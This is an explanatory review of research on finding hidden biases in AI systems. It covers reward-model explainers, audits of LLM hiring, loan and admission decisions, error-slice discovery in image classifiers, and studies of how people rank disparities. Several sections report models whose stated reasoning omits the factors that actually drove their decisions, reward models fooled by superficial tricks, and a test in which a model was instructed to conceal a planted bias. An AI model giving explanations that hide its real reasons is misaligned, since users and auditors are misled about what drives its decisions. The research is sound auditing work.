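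*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's scores. This explainer receives a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer, and proposes traits that might account for the difference. Another model then adds each trait to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal succeeds if adding the trait raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers then train the explainer to make proposals more like the successful ones.

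On 300 new pairs, 48% of the best version's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. About 25% would pass if rewriting moved each score up or down at random. The training therefore helped, but more than half of the proposals still failed.

He and colleagues next applied the method to 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering and grouping the proposals, they had six candidate biases:

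- padding an answer without adding substance
- using more polished or technical language
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- wording advice more assertively
- stating a precise degree of confidence.

Fifty pairs are enough to suggest candidate biases but not to show how common or strong each one is. The last one may not be a fault, since a precise degree of confidence is useful when justified.

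To test whether the candidates were useful, the researchers added these traits to rejected answers in a preference dataset and trained reward models to keep rejecting them. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. These are the scores on RewardHackBench, a test of whether superficial tricks fool a reward model:

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Data with the added traits |
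|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The added traits helped all three models, but ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. For the Skywork model, the added traits improved the result by less than half a point.

Both methods can find biases outside a fixed list, but they favour familiar ones. BiasScope uses known biases to provoke errors, then relies on a teacher to recognise new biases in the judge's explanations. Those explanations may not give the real reasons for the judge's verdicts. RewardExplainer learned from explanations by GPT-4o and from data chosen to include known tricks for fooling reward models. Most of its six candidate biases are variations on length, style and confidence, which researchers already suspected.

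BiasScope adds traits only to the worse answer, to see whether the judge starts to prefer it, so it can find traits the judge overrates but not traits the judge unfairly penalizes. RewardExplainer looks for traits that raise a score, so it could find a penalized trait only by describing its absence as a merit. The features in *What's In My Human Feedback?* can count for or against an answer, which allowed the search to find that raters were rejecting advice about sustainability.

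## Hiring, loan and admission decisions by language models

Recruitment platforms use language models to screen job applications, and the legal risks are growing. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). A model can generate an explanation for each decision, but the explanation may omit the factors that determined it.

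In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues describe an automated search for attributes that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. The search recovered preferences by gender and race that other researchers had already found by hand. It also found a few that earlier studies had not covered, such as a preference for loan applications written in formal language.

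### Swapping names by hand

The earlier work used counterfactual pairs, two versions of one input that differ, as far as possible, in a single attribute. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real CVs of IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They asked language models whether to interview each candidate, and every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

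With short prompts, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models tested. The gaps grew when the prompts also included the employer's name, the location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In one model, the average gap across the four warnings rose from 2 to 11 points. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, prompt and warning. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The text from Meta's careers page included phrases welcoming people of all backgrounds, but deleting them made little difference.

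Three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's details when they could answer only yes or no. When the researchers asked the models to reason first, they found no measurable gap until they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed when the name did. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, it chose to interview "Tamika Williams", citing 20 years of experience and leadership, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, citing an outdated format and a lack of modern technology experience.

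Removing names would not eliminate the bias. When researchers replaced names with membership of a college alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from comparable, mostly White colleges.

This was a group audit, since the researchers had picked race and gender in advance. They covered only two races and two genders, and their prompts included very little information about the job.

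### From 30 applications to a list of candidates

Arcuschin and colleagues automated both the choice of attributes and the writing of the pairs:

1. Compute an embedding of each application, sort the applications into ten clusters with k-means, and take three from each cluster.
2. Show these 30 applications to a language model and ask which attributes might influence a decision.
3. For each candidate attribute, have another model write two versions of every application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. Discard candidates whose pairs also change something else.
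4. Ask the model under test to decide on the original applications. Drop any attribute that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
5. Ask it to decide on both versions of each application, and test whether its decisions flip more often one way than the other. Drop any attribute that it cites in more than 30% of the flipped cases.

The model that proposes attributes is given only the applications, not the decisions, so the decisions can't influence which attributes it proposes. OpenBias takes a similar first step with captions for image generators, whereas BiasScope needs a list of known biases to start from.

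The prompt in step 2 narrows the search. It asks how a malicious or biased person might decide, and tells the model to look out for attributes that should not matter, such as protected ones. A capable model will answer with gender and race, so the proposals about language and tone are better evidence of what the method can discover.

For the hiring task, the researchers combined 1,336 CVs from Karvonen and Marks's dataset with a description of an IT job at Meta. They also generated 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications based on public data. They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. All seven date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of them.

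### Counting the flips

Suppose that an auditor has 1,000 loan applications, each in a formal and a casual version, and that a model decides on all 2,000:

| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 600 | 60 |
| Formal version rejected | 30 | 310 |

The model approves 660 formal versions and 630 casual ones, so formal language raises the approval rate by 3 percentage points. For 910 applications the wording made no difference. McNemar's test ignores these and asks whether the other 90 split more unevenly than a fair coin would. If b decisions flip one way and c the other, the statistic is

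(b − c)² / (b + c)

With flips of 60 and 30, the test statistic is (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10, which gives a p-value of about 0.0016. That would be convincing if formality were the only attribute tested. If it is one of 40 candidates, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and the result narrowly misses it. With twice as many applications and the same pattern, the flips would be 120 and 60, the statistic 20 and the p-value about 0.000008, which is well below the threshold.

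Decisions flip in both directions partly because a model's answers contain a random element. The model may approve an application once and reject the same application the next time, so a single flipped pair is weak evidence of bias. In one published example, a janitor applies for a loan and states an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 treated this as possible fraud when the applicant was Caucasian and as a strong income when he was African American. The evidence for a bias is that the model approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often across 1,490 pairs. The reported p-value suggests that roughly 120 decisions flipped in favour of the minority version and 30 against it.

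### Testing in stages

Testing each candidate bias takes two decisions per application from every model, so the number of model calls grows quickly. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore start with 200 applications and double the number at each stage. After each stage, they stop testing candidate biases for which the evidence is already clear and those with almost no chance of reaching significance.

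Checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm, so the early checks have to be stricter. The researchers use a rule from medical trials, called O'Brien-Fleming spending. If t is the share of the data used so far, the threshold at that stage is

2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value that gives the intended threshold when t = 1. For a final threshold of 0.00125, z is about 3.23. The threshold is then about 0.0000000001 after a quarter of the data and 0.000005 after half. Only an overwhelming result ends the test early, and the early checks add almost nothing to the risk of a false alarm.

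To drop candidate biases that are unlikely to reach significance, the researchers wait until at least 25 decisions have flipped, then simulate the rest of the test many times, assuming the effect seen so far is the true one. They stop the test if fewer than 1% of the simulations reach significance. They estimate that the two rules saved about a third of the cost. The whole study cost about $5,000, or $97 for each bias it reported.

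### Small preferences, all in the same direction

The table shows in how many of the seven models the search found each unstated preference, with the range of effects in percentage points:

| Preference | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models (2.8-5.1) | 5 models (1.5-2.8) | 3 models (2.6-6.0) |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 models (2.7-5.1) | 2 models (2.0-6.0) | 4 models (2.6-5.8) |
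| Minority religions | None | 1 model (3.7) | None |
| Spanish ability | 1 model (4.0) | None | None |
| Good English | None | 3 models (2.1-4.8) | None |
| Formal tone | None | 2 models (3.3-4.4) | None |

*Biases in the Blind Spot* counts 52 biases in total, but this treats different versions of one attribute as separate biases, such as changing a first name and changing a pronoun. The table contains 31 combinations of model, task and attribute. Few of these are likely to be flukes, because each of the 21 runs, one for each model and task, had at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. At most about one run would therefore be expected to contain a false alarm. The 5% limit covers only chance, so flaws in the pairs could still produce false results.

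All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial effects favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for the opposite bias, but they have no direct evidence. Comparing models before and after that training would test this directly.

The effects are smaller than the main gaps of 6 to 12 points in the hand-designed hiring study, perhaps because every model had to reason before deciding. Arcuschin and colleagues call their effects lower bounds because strict tests discard borderline cases. That makes the number of biases too low, but it makes their reported sizes too large, because small biases pass a strict test mostly when chance has exaggerated them. The average reported effect was 3.4 points, below the 4 to 5 points that the test can reliably detect at the usual sample sizes.

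The same weakness means that an attribute missing from the list may still matter. The researchers rewrote the hiring pairs for nine attributes three times and tested every version on the smaller Gemma model. Each attribute's effect kept the same direction and varied little between versions. But the four attributes that earlier runs had reported as biases raised the interview rate by 1.6 points on average, while the five that had not been significant raised it by 2.0. An employer might reasonably value some of those five, such as willingness to relocate.

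### Other studies of hiring

Newer hand-designed studies mostly find bias in the same direction. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in whether their names were typically Black or typically White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The models could answer only yes or no, so the study doesn't show what reasons they would have given.

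*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found higher scores for female names in a Japanese setting, significantly so in four of five models. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women than men with the same CV and rated the women as more qualified, but recommended paying them less. A search for bias that compares only interview decisions would miss this difference in pay.

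### Reasons that models leave out

Researchers already knew that a model's stated reasoning can be a poor guide to its decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found that models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that when models trained to reason rely on a hint in the prompt, they mention doing so less than 20% of the time.

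Arcuschin and colleagues found no sign that reasoning training makes a model more likely to state its preferences. They compared QwQ-32B with a model built on the same base but without the reasoning training. Each had three unstated biases on the loan task. Each model had cited about 97% of the attributes with a significant effect, so those did not count as unstated biases. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one task.

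Dropping attributes that the model openly cites helps an auditor find influences missing from its explanations. But it also removes the biggest effects, which matter to an auditor who wants to know what drives the decisions. In hiring, good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points in a follow-up test, but the search would not report it because the model cited it in 79% of its answers. Living in the same city as the job, instead of in a distant country, raised the rate by 20 points and would be left out for the same reason.

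The filter also makes models that talk about race look less biased. Grok 4.1 Fast often inferred university applicants' ethnicity from their names, and described one applicant as adding "diversity value". It mentioned minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. As a result, the search found no unstated biases for Grok in admissions, although Grok may weigh race as heavily as the other models do.

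Many of these attributes were removed before the test, so nobody measured whether they changed any decisions. In admissions, step 4 removed between 62 and 69 of the 79 candidate attributes, depending on the model.

Deciding what counts as a cited reason is difficult. Two of the researchers labelled 100 answers and agreed well with each other (0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model that made this judgement in the search matched their joint verdict 84% of the time. It tended to count passing mentions as reasons, so it probably removed some biases that should have stayed on the list.

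### Planted biases and repeated runs

To see what the search would miss, the researchers planted biases in the larger Gemma model by adding instructions to its prompt. They used 20 attributes, each in both directions, and told the model to hide the bias in half the cases and state it openly in the rest. The search caught 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), always in the right direction, and correctly left out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because it wrongly concluded that the model had cited the attribute.

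This was an easy test of sensitivity. The model was instructed always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other, a far stronger bias than a preference of 3 points. The 20 attributes also came from the search's own list of candidates, so the 85% doesn't cover biases missing from that list.

Repeating the whole search is more informative about small biases. Five runs on the loan task with the smaller Gemma model all found a gender bias. Four found preferences for good English and formal tone, and two found a preference for ethnic minorities. No run contradicted another. An auditor who ran the search once would have had a 60% chance of missing the preference for minorities.

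### Pairs that change more than one thing

The search proposed 556 different candidate biases for the three tasks, and the researchers discarded 235 of them (42%) because the pairs changed more than the intended attribute. They discarded 65% in hiring, 20% in loans and 27% in admissions. For instance, to test for a preference for prestigious universities, the writing model replaced a community college with Harvard, but also turned a two-year degree into a bachelor's degree. To make an applicant look older, it added jobs going back twenty years, which also made the applicant more experienced.

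Discarding such pairs was right, but it leaves gaps where attributes are hard to separate. Age is a protected attribute in many countries, but this version of it was not tested in hiring. Changing only a date of birth might have worked better.

A language model also rated the quality of the pairs from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently rated 75 pairs and came within one point of the model for 80% of them. This is a lenient measure of agreement, because a pair needed at least a 4 to count as acceptable, so a one-point difference could change the verdict.

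Some of the surviving pairs are debatable too. In the published example for Spanish ability, the CV gained not only fluent Spanish but also experience of translating documents. The researchers suspected that the models were reacting to ethnicity rather than to language skills, so they compared four languages on 200 CVs:

| Change in interview rate (points) | Spanish | French | German | Mandarin |
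|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +5.5 |

Spanish had the largest effect in three of the four models, which fits their suspicion but also fits the simpler explanation that Spanish is more useful than French or German to most American employers. None of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the comparison left out QwQ-32B, the only model in which the main search had found the preference.

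Names raise a similar problem because they can suggest social class or nationality as well as race. Karvonen and Marks offer some evidence that race itself matters. They used a separate set of invented texts to find a direction in each open model's internal representations that separated Black from White people, and a similar direction for gender. They then moved every input's representation to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 points, and also reduced the bias in the experiment that used colleges instead of names. These results do not fully settle the question, because the direction may also encode other differences between the two groups' texts.

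### The same loans in English, Arabic and Russian

Demidova and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to stage debates between members of different groups, in English, Arabic and Russian, and found biases in all three languages. Arcuschin and colleagues later tested the same model on loan applications in those languages. They supplied 64 comparisons based on the earlier study instead of searching for candidate biases, so this part of their work was a group audit.

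In English, six preferences were significant:

| Preferred applicant | Effect (points) | Cited as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Black over White (stated) | 5.0 | 1% |
| African American over White (stated) | 4.5 | 1% |
| Muslim over Jewish (stated) | 4.2 | 6% |
| Asian over European (by name) | 3.3 | 0% |
| Female over male (by name) | 3.3 | 15% |
| Muslim over Christian (stated) | 3.2 | 9% |

The researchers classify the preferences for Asian over European names and for Muslims over Christians as openly cited, although both are far below the paper's own 30% cutoff. By that cutoff, all six preferences are unstated.

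In Arabic, the only significant preference was for Latin American over Indian applicants (4.0 points). No preference was significant in Russian, but that doesn't show the model was fairer in Russian, because an effect can be significant in one language and narrowly miss the threshold in another even if the true effects are equal. Showing that the languages differ would require testing the difference directly, and the researchers did not report the nonsignificant Russian effects.

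The task and the way race is signalled seem to matter at least as much as the language. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names for job interviews in the study by Gao and colleagues, but here it favoured loan applicants who said they were Black.

### Candidates that nobody proposes

The search can test only attributes that a language model proposes after reading 30 applications. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding attributes from people who know the field, or repeatedly refining the list. Testing for a preference that depends on two attributes together, such as a preference for formal language from older applicants, would require an entry in the list that names both.

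The user must also decide whether an unstated preference is wrong. In a further test of 281 candidate preferences on the model Gemma 2 9B, the only unstated preference reported was for loans that were small relative to the applicant's income. Any sensible lender would consider that, whether or not the explanation mentions it. The p-value of 0.001 is also above the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0002. A preference for formal language is harder to judge. It may disadvantage people with less education, but a bank might argue that careful writers are careful borrowers, which it would need repayment data to support.

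Another way to find candidate biases is to start from a model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sample 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, with new answers sampled for each edit. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. When the second model renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

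Repeated sampling makes such a result much more convincing than a single flipped loan decision, and nobody had to suspect beforehand that variable names mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of them helped a second model predict which edits would change the behaviour, so the experiments were still necessary. But the method relies on the second model detecting something odd in the answers to a single prompt. If a model approves women's loans 3 percentage points more often than men's, each answer may look reasonable, and the preference appears only when someone compares hundreds of pairs.

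## Two experiments on how people read and rank the findings

A discovery method usually outputs sets of examples or a long list of disparities. Someone then has to say what the examples have in common or decide which disparities to investigate first. Two experiments studied how people do this. In one, computer science students described slices of photographs, and the researchers checked whether the descriptions were true. In the other, 500 members of the public compared disparities in the choices of simulated people.

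### From twenty photographs to a hypothesis

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects to study: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, which other researchers have used on X-rays, and four from PlaneSpot, a similar method. As a control, they added four random sets of photographs in which the model had missed that object. This made 60 slices, 40 of them from the two algorithms.

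The 15 participants were students with some training in machine learning. Each described 12 slices without knowing how the slices had been made. For each slice, they saw 20 photographs with the model's mistakes outlined in red, wrote down a group on which the model seemed to do badly, such as broccoli on pizza, and marked the photographs that belonged to it. This gave 180 hypotheses, with three people describing each slice.

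The researchers then calculated

gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on those that fit the description

and counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. Suppose the model recognises 75% of all trains. "Trains at night" would be correct if it recognised 50% of those, but incorrect if it recognised 60%, even though the model would still be worse at night.

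Checking every photograph against each hypothesis would have taken too long, so the researchers used samples. They had CLIP rank the photographs by similarity to the description, checked the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted. CLIP tends to favour clear views of an object, which are easier to recognise. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. To allow for this, the researchers compared each sample with those 100 photographs instead of the whole class.

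They could check only 136 of the hypotheses, because they found fewer than 15 fitting photographs for each of the others. The numbers checked in this table are inferred from the reported percentages and standard errors:

| Source of the slice | Hypotheses | Checked | Correct, of those checked | Correct, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 60 | About 44 | 73% | 53% |
| PlaneSpot | 60 | About 41 | 49% | 33% |
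| Random errors | 60 | About 51 | 35% | 30% |

The last column counts every unchecked hypothesis as wrong. This is too harsh, but it shows how much the result depends on those hypotheses. The algorithms led to more uncheckable hypotheses than random errors did, and some of these may describe rare groups, which a search is most needed to find.

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The evidence for it is weaker than the p-value (below 0.001) implies, because the roughly 44 hypotheses describe at most 20 slices and are not independent. People who saw only random errors were still correct about a third of the time, so a study without this control would have overstated how much the algorithms helped.

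The exact percentages also depend on how the researchers searched for photographs. In a small trial with five descriptions, they tried a search that gave more weight to the details each description added to the object, such as the zebras in "a giraffe with zebras". The model's accuracy on the matching photographs was 30% with this search and 47% with the original one, a 17-point difference that is almost as large as the 20-point threshold. But Domino ranked first and random errors last in every version of the analysis.

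### Slices that look convincing

Participants found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than the random errors. They also marked more of the photographs as fitting their description, about 13 out of 20 compared with 9 for the random errors. Developers often take such coherence as a sign that a slice is good. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, requires slices to be as coherent as possible so that people can interpret them.

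Coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Its correlation with correctness was 0.06 for the algorithms' slices. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the algorithms' slices. With only about 85 hypotheses, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

This is probably because the algorithms select photographs partly because the model got them wrong, so a slice can be coherent even if the model does well on the other photographs that fit the same description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, which cites Johnson and colleagues on this problem, presents a tool meant to collect every example that fits a description, so that users can test a hypothesis on the whole group.

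People also drew different conclusions from the same photographs. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and all three disagreed on 30%. Two auditors working alone might therefore report different biases for the same slice. More than one description can be correct, so Johnson and colleagues suggest that teams discuss several hypotheses for each slice.

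Several participants wanted to see more than 20 photographs, and one asked for a way to retrieve more to check a description. The researchers suggest showing users counterexamples, which here would be photographs that fit the description but the model got right. Doctors or content moderators might also read slices from their own field differently from students looking at photographs of giraffes and skis.

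### PlaneSpot and planted failures

PlaneSpot takes its embeddings from the model under test, whereas Domino used CLIP in this study. PlaneSpot reduces each embedding to two numbers and adds the model's confidence as a third. It then clusters the photographs with a mixture model, as Domino does, and ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. This favours clusters that are both large and badly classified. A cluster with 40 errors in 50 photographs scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, while one with 10 errors in 10 photographs scores 10, as does one with 100 errors in 1,000.

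*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot along with SpotCheck, a test in which the researchers know all the failures because they planted them. SpotCheck generates simple drawings of shapes and trains a model to detect squares. To plant a failure, it chooses a combination of features, such as a square and a circle, and mislabels every training image that has it. The models were wrong on nearly all images with the planted combinations and right on 99% of the others.

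A method gets credit for finding a failure if its relevant slices together cover at least 80% of the affected images. A slice is relevant if at least 80% of its images belong to that failure, and it is a false discovery if it isn't relevant to any. The researchers ran four methods on 100 such models, each with one to three planted failures. They also planted failures in models trained on real photographs, for which they lowered both thresholds to 50%:

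| Method | Failures found in drawings | False discoveries in drawings | Failures found in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The best method missed more than half of the planted failures in photographs. All four methods did worse when a model had several failures, often because they merged two or more into one slice. For the drawings, the researchers tuned each method on 20 extra models with known failures, which an auditor looking for unknown failures can't do.

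The false discovery rates were low partly because nearly every error in the drawings came from a planted failure, which left few stray errors to form a false slice. In the study with people, which used ordinary errors, about half of the checked hypotheses from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong. That figure isn't directly comparable to the false discovery rate, because a reader can misdescribe a real failure. PlaneSpot did better than Domino on planted failures, but Domino had a higher share of correct hypotheses in the study with people, though the difference was not significant.

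### Newer methods, mostly without readers

Researchers still score most newer methods on failures they already know about. The usual measure is Precision@10. For each known group, it is the share of the ten most typical examples in the best-matching discovered slice that belong to the group.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predict the class from those concepts. It clusters the misclassified images by the concepts that contribute most to the errors, and names each cluster after the concepts that most affect which images belong to it. On the Waterbirds dataset, its Precision@10 was 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino on the same model. However, the background, which causes the known bias, was one of the labelled concepts, so the result doesn't show that the method can name an attribute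 that isn't a labelled concept.

CB-SLICE also ranks slices for users to inspect by a form of coherence, giving priority to those whose images resemble one another and share the same wrong prediction. Because the slices contain only errors, a user couldn't tell from them that the model correctly classified about 80% of the landbirds on water in Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues judged the previously unknown slices by inspecting examples themselves, and their main experiments involved no outside users.

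*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with hypotheses instead of clusters. A language model proposes reasons an object detector might fail, such as a person partly hiding a bicycle. A second model scores how well each object fits a hypothesis, and the method keeps the hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises. The scored objects include ones the detector got right, which avoids the main cause of misleading slices.

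The same team built a benchmark for such methods. Three computer vision researchers described 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching them to images. On the benchmark's object detection part, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for an earlier method, HiBug2. Of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses, 74% matched a known failure, but Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these matches, and GH-ESD had used the same language model to generate the hypotheses. The team had also replaced the detectors' other errors with correct answers, which left few chance errors to support a false hypothesis. Nobody tested whether users would draw correct conclusions from the method's output.

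A person can also help during the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an example and an annotator says whether it belongs to the slice. Picking the examples whose predicted membership was least certain worked best. For one slice of a dataset of toxic comments, 250 labels out of 12,504 were enough to identify members with 86% accuracy. But the experiment used labels already in the dataset instead of an annotator, so it doesn't show how consistently people would answer.

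Some tools have had less demanding tests with people. In a study for *HiBug2* (2025), all four participants preferred it to its predecessor on each of four criteria, including how useful its slices seemed. The study did not check whether the participants' conclusions were true. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) checks its measures of how potent and diverse failures are against human judgment, but does not test what readers learn from the failures.

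*VISLIX* (2025) let experts explore and edit slices of a car detector's results, which helped one of them spot cars the human labellers had missed. Another searched for cars in snow, adjusted the slice until it contained 13 errors, and concluded that snow and poor visibility could affect the detector. The reported precision and recall imply that the slice contained only three correct detections. Because the expert chose how many errors to include, those figures can't show how well the detector works in snow.

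### A list of 506 disparities

When a search returns hundreds of disparities, people also have to decide which ones matter. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how people do this, conducted in two rounds in August and October 2026. The researchers first listed everyday situations in which a language model, GPT-5.4, made different choices when it played people from different groups.

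The researchers fixed the groups in advance. They compared six racial groups, three gender identities and five political positions, from very conservative to very liberal. They left the situations open, using activities from the American Time Use Survey, an official classification of how Americans spend their days. They paired 268 activities with race, gender and politics to get 804 combinations, and for each one the procedure was:

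1. GPT-5.4 writes a situation with two reasonable actions, without hinting at the attribute under test.
2. It invents 20 people for each group, with a short description of each.
3. Playing each person in turn, it chooses one of the actions.
4. The disparity is the highest share of any group choosing an action minus the lowest.
5. If the disparity is significant at the 5% level, the situation goes on the list. If not, GPT-5.4 can write a new one, with three attempts allowed in all.

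In one situation, the person has a painful rash and can either book a clinic appointment in an app or phone a smaller clinic nearby. Of the 20 Asian characters, 18 chose the app, while none of the Native American or Pacific Islander characters did, a difference of 90 percentage points.

Two researchers removed situations that gave away the attribute or made no sense, which left 506. This number doesn't measure how common such biases are, because the procedure was repeated until it found one and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing. Even if there were no real differences, three attempts at the 5% level would produce a significant result for 14% of combinations, about 115 of the 804.

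The researchers gave 306 of the situations to two other models to see whether the disparities were specific to GPT-5.4. The groups' choices followed a broadly similar order in 93% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94% for Qwen3.8-Max. But both models played characters that GPT-5.4 had written, and the instructions for writing them included the question that the situation was meant to raise, so a description could suggest which action the character would choose. If GPT-5.4 wrote unusually cautious descriptions for one group by chance, the other models would reproduce that caution. A stronger test would have each model write its own characters.

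Some patterns recurred across unrelated situations. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking form, 40% of the time, while White, Black and Asian characters did so 57% of the time. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy. In almost half of the situations, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, although GPT-5.4 had given them different personalities.

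### What people wanted reviewed

The researchers recruited 500 adults in the United States and showed them pairs from the same 306 situations. Participants chose which situation in each pair deserved priority in a review of AI bias. They made 8,010 comparisons, so each situation appeared about 52 times. A statistical model then turned these choices into a priority score for each situation, using the same formula that reward models use to turn choices between answers into scores.

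When different people saw the same pair, they made the same choice only 52.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. This is the level of agreement expected if people typically split 62% to 38% on a pair. The combined ranking still contained some information, because the scores of 70 situations differed significantly from the average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random. There was not enough data to tell whether the other 236 situations had above-average or below-average priority.

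Participants gave larger disparities higher priority only for political differences, and the correlation was modest (0.26). For race and gender, it was close to zero. Participants most often said they based their choices on the situation, but the broad area of life, such as work or childcare, explained only 6% of the variation in priority.

Situations were also more likely to rank high if all members of a group made the same choice or if the consequences were serious. Some participants also mentioned how many people a situation could affect. One preferred a case about meals to one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats". Unanimity within a group, the seriousness of the consequences, the size of the disparity, the attribute and how often the situation arises together explained 30% of the variation.

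In the highest-priority situation, characters waited for a job interview. Thirteen of the 20 Pacific Islander characters joined the other applicants' conversation, while all the White and Asian characters sat apart. In the lowest-priority situation, characters decided whether to read a child the last page of a picture book, and 17 very conservative characters read it, compared with only 8 liberal ones. High-priority cases came from nearly every area of life in the survey, so an audit limited to hiring would have included the job interview but missed the cases from other areas.

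### Stereotypes that seemed realistic

The first 199 participants also explained their choices in writing. The researchers analysed 451 usable explanations from 88 of them. Participants knew that the choices they read about came from a simulation, but some treated them as facts about real people. One described liberals who ordered through an app as "too lazy".

The explanations tended to depend on two judgments: whether the group was a legitimate reason for the choice, and whether the difference matched what the participant expected. The table gives the number of explanations of each kind:

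| | Difference was expected | Difference was unexpected, or no expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Group is not a legitimate reason | Stereotype, flagged (40) | Arbitrary, flagged (27) |
| Group is a legitimate reason | Realistic, set aside (28) | Distorted, flagged (51) |

A familiar stereotype could go unquestioned because it looked realistic. When a stranger tried the front door in one situation, 16 of the 20 female characters set off an outdoor siren, compared with 3 of the male ones. One participant objected that this made women seem afraid of anyone at the door, but another thought it fitted how a woman would behave.

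Some participants also flagged results for contradicting a stereotype. When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female characters did, one participant wrote that the numbers seemed wrong because women are more attentive to children. This participant might not have flagged a system that reproduced the stereotype.

These explanations show that stereotypes can affect what people flag, but they don't show how often this happens. Only 13 explanations, from eight people, used a stereotype to defend a disparity, and nine, from seven people, used one to reject a disparity. People may also have given reasons they thought of only after choosing.

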